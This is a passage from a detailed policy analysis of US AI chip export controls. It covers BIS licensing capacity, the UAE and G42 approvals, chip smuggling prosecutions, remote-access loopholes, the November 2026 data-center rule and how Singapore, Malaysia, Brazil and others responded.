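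The administration wants to expand BIS, mainly in enforcement. Its fiscal 2027 budget request would add 370 enforcement positions, bringing that total to 669, but only 38 positions in the unit that handles licensing. More investigators would help catch smugglers but would do little to help BIS study a data center in Jeddah before the chips leave. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 54 checks on buyers before shipment and 1,786 after.

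The workload is also growing. The November 2026 rule added five countries to the license requirement and created another requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that firms with sales under way got 90 days to obtain licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests little confidence in the bureau's own capacity.

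Case-by-case licensing can also favor applicants with access to officials. Nvidia can get a phone call returned, but a small exporter or a small country may not be able to. People familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that Kessler can veto nearly every license, that Lutnick often wants the final word, and that Kessler tells frustrated companies to call him. Bloomberg's source close to the agency denied the part about Lutnick. Some firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn where their applications stood.

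Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* reports that the 2025 Gulf permissions for Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras came with dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each one separately. These negotiations use up scarce staff time, and the investment terms add a further inequality by shutting out buyers who can't afford to invest.

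This suggests that case-by-case review as its defenders describe it, with experts fitting the conditions to each site, needs a larger and more stable bureau than the one that exists. It does not show that case-by-case review is a bad idea in principle.

### Is the July 2026 rule still case-by-case?

The rule is case-by-case licensing only in a loose sense, because BIS still judges which companies join the UAE's approved list but no longer reviews individual shipments for those on it. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) argues that the change was overdue because the old rules treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

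But several of the arguments for licensing depend on repeated review, which the July rule gives up. BIS can't tailor conditions to G42's next data center if G42 doesn't have to apply for a license. Drift also becomes easier, because BIS won't receive an application showing that a site has doubled in size. BIS keeps some leverage, because it can remove a company from the list and because G42's approval expires in April 2027. But removing a national champion is a much bigger step than delaying one license, so officials are likely to hesitate.

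Ending these reviews saves too little staff time to be justified on that ground. The Federal Register text puts the saving at about 50 applications a year, less than 0.2 percent of the 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025, and those 50 would have included some of the largest AI chip orders in the world.

The November rule has a stronger safeguard against a similar problem. Its exemption for American-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries requires the exporter to report the transactions, as Morrison Foerster notes. The July rule attaches no comparable condition to G42's chips.

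### Rules with some room for judgment

Some supporters of the Gulf deals want published criteria. The Middle East Institute's memo, which welcomes the November 2025 approvals, recommends that Commerce release the security requirements and set a timeline for delivery after approval. Chavez would judge applicants on their alignment with the United States, the intended use of the chips, the strength of local institutions, and the size of the project. Officials would still need judgment to apply these criteria, but a company in Kuala Lumpur could see what it had to improve. Publishing them would reduce US flexibility somewhat, and perhaps US bargaining power, because a government that has met every condition will expect its chips.

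Trusted data center programs go further and approve an operator in advance. The United States created one in 2024, the Data Center Validated End User program, which offered standing approval in return for audits and reports. By October 2025, when Chavez wrote, no Gulf company appeared to have joined. He suggests that the requirements may have been too strict or that governments preferred custom deals. Both may be true, and the second helps explain the first, because few companies will accept audits if their government can negotiate for the chips directly. The July rule borrowed the program's basic idea, a list of approved recipients, without the published audits.

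Congress could also limit the executive's discretion directly.

| Measure | What it does | Latest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Brian Mast's AI chip bill | Requires licenses for certain chips; gives Congress a review of sales to China and other adversaries | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–2 on January 21, 2026 |
| BIS Licensing Efficiency Act | Requires decisions within 90 days, status notices, quarterly reports and an audit | Introduced and sent to committee on April 15, 2026 |
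| Representative Gregory Meeks's amendment | Contains similar licensing provisions | Drafted for the House in June 2026 |
| Entity List reporting law | Requires annual reports to Congress on certain licenses and end-use checks | Signed in August 2025 |

Only the reporting law is known to be in force as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

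The Mast bill has the broadest support, judging by the committee vote reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), although the White House opposes its approach. The bill's review is aimed at adversaries, so it would not have given Congress a say over chip exports to the UAE.

U.S. Congress' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), from Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa, addresses licensing delays. BIS already misses its 90-day limit, so the bill's useful parts are those that would expose missed deadlines. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, BIS would have to explain the delay to applicants still waiting after 120 days and publish its processing times every quarter. The amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would also give expert licensing officers an "essential role" in every review, apparently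 in response to reports about Kessler's vetoes. Neither text would require BIS to explain why one country gets chips and another doesn't.

The 2025 law doesn't do that either. It covers companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military buyers, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). G42 and Humain are on neither list, so their licenses don't appear in the reports.

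Even if a bill gave Congress a veto over Gulf chip sales, Congress could block a sale only by passing a resolution that the president could veto. In 2019, both houses passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

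## Have the Gulf approvals made controls on China harder to enforce?

The most serious worry about the Gulf approvals is that China will end up using the chips, though no public case shows that it has. Most known enforcement failures involve Southeast Asia, and many began before G42 or Humain had a license. But the approvals, and above all the July 2026 rule, removed some of the paperwork that might help BIS notice a failure in the Gulf.

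Chinese companies have several ways to get at chips they can't buy openly, and US rules have treated them very differently.

| Route | What happens | License needed before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical diversion | Someone ships the chips on to China | Yes |
| Subsidiary purchase | A Chinese company's foreign arm buys the chips and runs them abroad | Yes since 2023, according to BIS, but exporters had doubts after May 2025 |
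| Remote access | A Chinese company rents chips that someone else owns abroad | Generally no |

Until last month, no rule covered most remote access, so BIS can't be blamed for failing to enforce one. Press coverage often lumps remote access together with smuggling.

### G42 and Huawei

US officials were suspicious of G42 before it received any of its licenses. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US intelligence agencies had warned about the company's work with large Chinese firms, including Huawei, and feared that it could pass on American technology. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. Part of the concern was that G42 used Huawei equipment, because a supplier that maintains a network is well placed to see what runs on it.

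G42 denied having ties to the Chinese government or military. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 then removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. This response is fairly convincing on equipment, which an American partner working on site can check, but less so on relationships, because nobody outside the company can see what its engineers share with old contacts.

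The most damaging public evidence is still the October 2025 allegation about Huawei and Chinese missiles, though the US government hasn't published the intelligence behind it. If the allegation is accurate, G42 once gave Huawei something of military value, which is a bad sign in a company that now receives unlimited Nvidia chips. But it would not show that any American chips were diverted. Commerce staff reportedly warned of risks before the July upgrade, but they did not report missing chips.

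No public court case, penalty or inspection report shows that anyone has diverted chips licensed for G42 or Humain. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither company had a license before November 2025 and smuggling cases usually take many months to reach a court. If someone had diverted chips this summer, the public probably wouldn't know yet.

A better reason to doubt that G42 would ship chips to China is that selling even a few thousand processors to a broker would put its larger plans at risk. The company has a one-gigawatt cluster to fill and needs Nvidia's next two generations of chips. Renting computing power to a Chinese customer is more tempting, because the chips stay where they are approved to be and the customer pays by the hour.

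The July rule could also help smugglers with no connection to G42. Distributors don't have to be on the approved list, so a dishonest distributor in Dubai has a reason to put an approved customer's name on the paperwork. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists this risk among the rule's "compliance pitfalls", and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep fully screening buyers and end uses.

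Under the old system, BIS would have seen a false claim of this kind in a license application before the servers shipped, but now the seller has to catch it. When goods leave the United States, exporters still file customs data that BIS can consult afterwards, but they file none for a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Dubai. BIS therefore sees less than it did, though nobody has shown that a smuggler has taken advantage of this.

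### What the smuggling cases look like

Federal prosecutors have brought several AI chip cases since the Gulf deals. Four of them give a sense of the range:

| Announced | Court | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | A small company sent H100s and other Nvidia chips toward China in at least 20 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people exported 400 A100s; agents stopped a further 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s |
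| December 2025 | Texas | A network exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
| March 2026 | New York | Three people tied to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, diverted servers through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth |

Prosecutors announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said that China could buy H200s legally. One company and its owner had pleaded guilty by then. Workers in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

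The New York case matters most for the Gulf because prosecutors say the defendants fooled auditors by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers while the real ones went to China. David Sacks had argued in 2025 that AI servers are easy to police because an inspector can count the racks. Counting evidently isn't enough, and someone also has to switch the machines on, check serial numbers, or get location data from the chips.

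None of these cases depended on a license for the Gulf, and the timing mostly rules out the Gulf deals as a cause. The California shipments allegedly began in October 2022 and the Texas scheme in October 2024. The deals may have encouraged later smugglers to think the rules were lenient, but most of them would not have reached court yet.

The end of the diffusion rule explains a little more. Under the rule, a large server order from a company in Malaysia or Singapore would have needed a license from May 2025, so BIS could have asked why an obscure firm wanted billions of dollars' worth. Small schemes would still have avoided the license requirement if the buyer was willing to lie on a certificate. The 400 A100s in the Florida case total about 2 million TPP, far below the 26.9 million that the rule let a single buyer import each year without a license.

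Prosecutions are also a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is twice the number of chips Commerce licensed for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. The estimate predates the Gulf deals, and its range is too wide to serve as a baseline for detecting a change after them.

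### A year of doubt about subsidiaries

The clearest self-inflicted failure concerns Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required licenses for sales to them since November 17, 2023, but after the May 2025 announcement, an exporter with an order from a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Thailand, for example, could reasonably wonder whether that requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on Sunday, May 31, 2026, with about a page of guidance, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS reasoned that the license requirement predates the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements never covered the earlier one. On this view, the law had been the same since 2023 and exporters had been confused about it.

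BIS has a decent case. On January 15, more than four months before the guidance, it published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with Chinese parents, including buyers outside China. That policy would make little sense if these exports did not require a license.

But an exporter had to work this out by comparing a press release with several layers of regulation, and BIS had said it was largely ignoring the sentence that contained the requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes an "ambiguity" that the guidance closed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department itself created the opening in May 2025.

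The difference matters to anyone who shipped chips in that year. If BIS is right, those sales broke the law, and the guidance points exporters to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. If the department had left a loophole, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a seller knew the sales were illegal. NTD reports that it is unclear how many chips were shipped. BIS also told data centers acting in good faith that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", so the guidance limited future purchases without undoing past ones.

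This failure came from the way BIS rescinded the diffusion rule, and one more sentence in the May 2025 press release would have prevented it. The Gulf deals contributed at most indirectly, if the administration dropped the rule partly for the Gulf's sake, as the Council on Foreign Relations maintains. Even then, BIS could have removed the caps on the UAE without creating doubt about how the rules apply to a Chinese subsidiary in Bangkok.

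A related enforcement gap followed from a trade truce with Beijing rather than from the Gulf approvals. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying through new, unlisted subsidiaries. Two months later, after the truce, BIS suspended the change for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The suspension shows that Washington will bargain over enforcement with China directly, which arguably damages credibility more than bargaining with Abu Dhabi.

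### Rented chips and Megaspeed

Remote access is the oldest of these gaps. In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that cloud computing fell outside the rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company renting servers in Malaysia was not a national security problem at that time, but such rentals had become a business model by the mid-2020s. BIS did not act until November 2026, when John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

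The Wall Street Journal described two examples in 2025. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. An Indonesian telecommunications company bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data center meant to serve an AI company in Shanghai. Both arrangements appear to have been legal, or close enough that the companies saw no need to hide the chips.

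Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is the largest and least clear case. It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, which had grown out of a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion.

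The figures have since grown, and they differ. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, her ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made possible more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. The $12 billion figure may include deals unrelated to China, or orders that Nvidia never filled. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including his relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

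Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while McQue places it in Singapore. For an ordinary news story this hardly matters, but the legal position turns on it:

- If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, Nvidia's partners needed a license for every advanced chip they sold it, wherever the chips went.
- If Megaspeed is really Singaporean and rented its chips to Chinese customers, it probably broke no US export rule before November 2026.
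- If any chips physically went to China without a license, someone committed a serious violation whoever owns the company.

The allegations remain unproven, and a single company could fit more than one of these descriptions at different times.

Megaspeed didn't need to negotiate with anybody to buy its chips. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were outside the license requirement, so BIS never had to review the buyer before the chips left. G42, by contrast, had to wait months for its first license and accept security terms. Judging only by the checks before shipment, Nvidia chips were much harder to buy in the Gulf than in those three countries in 2025, which supports the defenders of case-by-case review. It supports them less after July 2026, when G42 could also buy without applying for a license.

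The diffusion rule might have slowed Megaspeed's later purchases, because a buyer of that size would have used up a large part of a country's cap or had to pass a security review. But it couldn't have affected what the company bought before 2025. The rule's rescission therefore explains some of this failure, but less than a fifteen-year-old interpretation of the word "export" does.

### The rule of November 2026

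BIS had been working on a remote access rule for some time. The rule runs to 132 pages and appeared only days after Huang resigned, so officials must have written most of it earlier. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, and the scandal may well have determined when it came out. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

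Its central provision, a new § 744.24, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center "wherever located" if the exporter knows the center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The provision also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a middleman. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately avoids asking questions can't claim ignorance.

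"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is a low threshold by the standards of the industry:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 GB300s

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent about four within the limit. The 2,300 chips in the Indonesian case total roughly 83 million TPP, about seven times the limit. A company running 760 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for the most advanced models. The exempted amount is therefore too small to train a frontier model, but it is enough to adapt an existing model or serve one to many users.

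A renter might try to stay under the limit by spreading its work over many sites. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked" data centers together, meaning those networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. Training a large model requires closely connected chips, so the provision should catch most attempts to split up training. It will be less effective against a company that runs a finished model at a dozen unconnected sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked sites.

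The control also applies to the chips after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia takes on large Chinese customers a year after its servers arrive, its owner or operator has to get a license then, even if it had no part in the original export.

Two features weaken the rule. BIS will judge applications case by case, whereas the policy it published in January presumes denial when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to buy the chips. So a firm in Hangzhou has a better chance of getting permission to rent a cluster of Blackwell chips in Frankfurt than to own one there. The license requirement also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that people see online. Some of the largest Chinese users of computing power abroad are social media and shopping companies. The companies that rent chips to them will have to distinguish a recommender system from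 a language model running on the same chips, which requires knowing what a customer does with the chips as well as who it is.

The rule set a separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whose governments had no deal like the UAE's. It also narrows the ways foreign foundries can show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted destination isn't a controlled AI chip.

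Accounts of the dates differ, mostly because the rule became public in stages:

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| November 15, 2026 | Date on BIS's press release |
| November 16 | BIS files the text for public inspection |
| November 19 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| December 1 | First monthly reports due on exempt sales in the five countries |
| January 19, 2027 | Comments close |
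| February 17, 2027 | Deadline for data centers already serving large Chinese customers |

The December and February dates come from an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), and the February date matches 90 days from publication. Johnson reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had those 90 days to get licenses, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's text gives that time to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter with a new order from Kuala Lumpur needed a license starting November 19, though some shipments already in transit had a 30-day allowance. Johnson also described the control as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but its purpose is to reach data centers in other countries.

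A data center that misses the February deadline and keeps its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". This is closer to a warning about the next order than a punishment for the current one, and it relies on the same leverage over future chips that defenders of the Gulf deals emphasize. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS had told operators in two opinions that remote access was allowed. If it now treats some of those deployments as violations, its threats will become more credible but its assurances will become less so.

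### Does the new rule apply to G42?

Critics of the July rule feared that it had removed the limits on who could use G42's chips, because those limits were attached to licenses G42 no longer needed. The November rule restores a large part of those limits.

The July rule exempted approved entities in the UAE from a destination-based license requirement in Part 742 of the regulations. It left them subject to the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. The only relevant change to those controls was that taking the UAE off the missile list lifted some missile-related restrictions in §§ 744.3 and 744.6, as Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) explains, and these are unrelated to renting out computing power. The new control on data centers is in Part 744 and applies wherever the data center is. The exemption for American companies doesn't lift this control, because it covers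 only the separate license requirement for the five countries.

If G42 wants to provide a Chinese company with more computing power than about 300 GB300s supply, someone has to get a license, even though G42 is on the approved list. The same applies to Microsoft or Oracle in Abu Dhabi. Three hundred chips would be less than half a percent of the roughly 64,000 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold.

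This closes a gap that lasted from July 10 to November 19, during which no published rule generally stopped G42 from renting newly imported chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work. The agreement between the two governments may have barred this privately. There is no public evidence that G42 rented to anyone it shouldn't have.

Some earlier restrictions have not been restored. The May 2025 agreement reportedly excluded Chinese companies from the chips altogether, while the November rule lets them rent a small amount freely and apply for more. More importantly, the November 2025 licenses required G42 to report to BIS and meet security standards whoever its customers were. The new rule requires G42 to investigate its customers, but if it concludes that none of them is Chinese, it has no reason to file an application, and BIS has no document to check. If a front company in Singapore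 with a hidden Chinese owner broke the rule's intent in this way, only G42 would be in a position to notice.

The new arrangement is in one respect better for credibility than the old one. G42's license conditions were confidential, so other governments couldn't learn from them, whereas § 744.24 is public and applies equally to operators in Johor and Abu Dhabi. BIS also warns in the rule that it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may downgrade their export status. That gives the UAE a reason to prevent evasion, since it could lose the valuable status it has just received.

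### How much is a shortage of staff to blame?

BIS's staff shortage explains the smuggling better than it explains the other developments discussed here. Diversion was already illegal, but catching it takes investigators and site visits. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer can't visit warehouses in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia often enough to deter smugglers, particularly those with dummy servers to show inspectors.

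More staff at BIS would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Indonesia, because the rental was lawful. A staff shortage also did not cause BIS to leave out subsidiaries when it announced the end of the diffusion rule, though a better-staffed bureau might have answered exporters' questions in less than a year.

The November rule will test BIS's capacity in a new way. BIS has to administer the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A data center that applied on the first day had 90 days to get an answer, which is longer than BIS's average for 2025 but much shorter than the waits that most firms in the CSIS survey reported. If BIS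 can't decide in time, operators will have to either drop customers it might have approved or keep serving customers it might have refused.

In the Gulf, the problem is more a lack of information than a lack of staff. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, which makes the country better covered than most of Southeast Asia. But that officer now has to track chips going to G42, Core42 and eight American companies, and has no license applications showing how many were due to arrive.

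## What do countries with worse access complain about?

Since November 19, 2026, Singtel, Singapore's state-controlled telecommunications company, has needed a US license for chips that G42 can import freely. If the Gulf approvals have damaged the credibility of US controls, the damage should be visible in places like Singapore, where officials can compare Singtel's treatment with G42's. But governments complained about unequal access before the Gulf deals, and some of the first objections came from Europe.

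### The middle tier of January 2025

The diffusion rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle tier, which capped their chip imports. CEPA singled out Estonia and Poland as democratic allies that the rule restricted. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was also in the middle tier, while Spain, which joined 33 years later, was in the top tier.

The European Commission objected the day the rule came out. In a joint statement, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits.

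The rule conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely. A Polish company's data center in Berlin would not have qualified for the exemption that a French company's data center in the same city could use. The caps also clashed with the Commission's February 2025 plan for AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. One gigafactory would have held twice as many chips as a middle-tier country could import in three years under ordinary licenses, so its operator would have needed trusted status.

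Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly criticized the rule, and the Polish government pressed the United States to lift the limits. Poland had a good case because it spends a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member and hosts thousands of American troops.

Every middle-tier country had the same basic cap, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, whatever its size. That is about one chip for every 27 Estonians and one for every 29,000 Indians. Estonia was unlikely to need more than that soon, so it objected mostly to being placed in the middle tier, while India could reasonably complain that the cap was too low.

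Switzerland was somewhere in between, and it sought talks with Washington. Its national supercomputer, Alps, contains 10,752 Nvidia processors of the H100's generation, with a combined performance of about 170 million TPP. A second machine of that size would have used more than a fifth of the Swiss cap. Israel lost an exemption it had held as a member of group A:6, even though Nvidia has thousands of engineers there.

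India and Singapore raised chip access in wider negotiations. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a "roadmap" for building American AI infrastructure in India. In early May Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government was discussing both AI chip access and tariffs on medicines with Washington. Both came before the Gulf deals, so the idea that chip access was negotiable can't have started with G42.

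Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry, partners and allies. In practice, the whole group then regained its earlier access. Poland and the three Baltic states bid jointly for a gigafactory in June 2025. In October, Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced 12,600 GB300s for a site at Sines in Portugal. These chips total about 500 million TPP, nearly two-thirds of Portugal's former cap. As American and British firms, they might have won an authorization outside the cap anyway, so the project may have been possible without the rescission, although the rescission made it simpler.

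With the rescission, the US returned Poland to its previous position without telling the Polish government why it had ranked Poland below Spain or what would keep that from happening again.

### Saudi Arabia and Israel

Among the countries with worse access than the UAE, Saudi Arabia is the most similar to it. On November 18, 2025, at the White House, the Saudi crown prince raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, and Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. Commerce authorized chips for Humain the next day. A Saudi official could point out that both countries have made huge investment pledges and received defense designations, but only the UAE is in group A:5.

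Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's status. Equal treatment for Humain would mean a place on a list like the one that lets G42 buy without licenses. Israel needs no license for AI chips, so the same status would mainly give it easier access to other goods and higher standing.

Just Security expected Riyadh and Jerusalem to ask for the same treatment. If they have, they may well have done so privately. Abu Dhabi lobbied for its upgrade for years, according to Semafor, and most of that was private. A lack of public complaints from the other two governments is therefore weak evidence that they are content.

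### Singapore and Malaysia

The five countries that BIS added to the license requirement in November 2026 have been much more vocal. Singapore was concerned about its reputation. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes a government spokesperson saying the country does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Two ministries also said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

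Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The UAE's approved list gives G42 something close to that. The November rule exempts only buyers with an American headquarters or parent from the new country requirement.

Singapore can also cite its cooperation with the US. It charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips. It has investigated whether Megaspeed falsely declared the destination of servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore and the US have agreed to stay in contact about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

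Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, the day before the US chip rule took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data center operators to comply with it. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data centers that serve third parties. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

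On December 1 Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who was importing the chips, and that he had asked the United States for a list (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Malaysia lacks this information partly because of its own rules. Since July 14, 2025, it has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export, transship or move American AI chips through the country. But the permit rule covers only chips leaving Malaysia, so importers that keep their chips there have nothing to file, and smugglers are unlikely to apply. Exporters must now report exempt sales, but to the US government.

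Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim made a different complaint the same day. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told Trump the same thing in Manila.

Anwar described a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule includes no such provision. The rule's country requirement covers advanced chips sent to Malaysia or transferred within the country. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand from trade talks, or he may have confused that demand with the rule. His refusal doesn't directly contradict the rule, which leaves Chinese companies free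 to build chip factories in Malaysia.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia first reviewed the effects of the US curbs on AI chip exports, while analysts warned about lost investment, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On November 27, its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government had prepared three measures in response (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). Nvidia shipments to Indonesia and three other Southeast Asian countries had already been delayed by then, Alfianto (2026) reports in *Indonesia Masuk Daftar Penundaan Pengiriman Chip Nvidia, Apa Penyebabnya?*.

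Thai officials are the least worried. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, the head of Thailand's Board of Investment, expects little harm because Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia face the same terms and Thailand's main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). He also argued that extra reporting would make Thai projects look more trustworthy. The central bank expects a limited impact too, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

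Narit's argument works if investors choose only among those four countries, but India also competes for data centers and is not on the list. The exemption that reassures Narit may also hurt Thai companies, because American cloud firms can skip a license that their local competitors need (The Nation, *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026). The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, is more pessimistic than the government. It sees a risk to data center projects worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion), according to a December 2026 report in Bangkokbiznews. It says the risk to each project depends on how much the project relies on the technology and how close it is to Chinese companies.

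In Brazil, the clearest early objection came from the software industry association ABES, which warned of higher costs, weaker investment and unequal treatment of Brazilian and American companies (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). Universities and research centers may also face extra steps. President Lula's government was still assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*). The government has a direct interest because the rule could affect a supercomputer it plans to buy and data centers it subsidizes through tax breaks (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*).

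Brazil is the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) finds no explanation in the rule for including it. The newsletter's best guess is the large data center TikTok plans at the port of Pecém. That is plausible, since ByteDance, the company that founded TikTok, is Chinese. But if that data center is the concern, requiring a license for every Brazilian university is a clumsy way to address it.

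### Which complaints are about the Gulf?

| Complaint | Example | Would it exist without the Gulf deals? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair ranking | Poland ranked below Spain; Brazilian firms treated worse than American ones | Yes, though the UAE's upgrade adds a new comparison |
| Unpredictability | Malaysia seeking clarification the day before the rule took effect | Yes |
| Economic loss | Delayed Nvidia shipments to Southeast Asia | Yes |
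| Pressure to choose sides | Anwar's refusal to exclude Chinese investors | Yes |

The January 2025 complaints came four months before the Gulf deals, so they cannot be about those deals. Poland and Portugal were then in the same tier as the UAE, and they complained about ranking below Germany and Spain.

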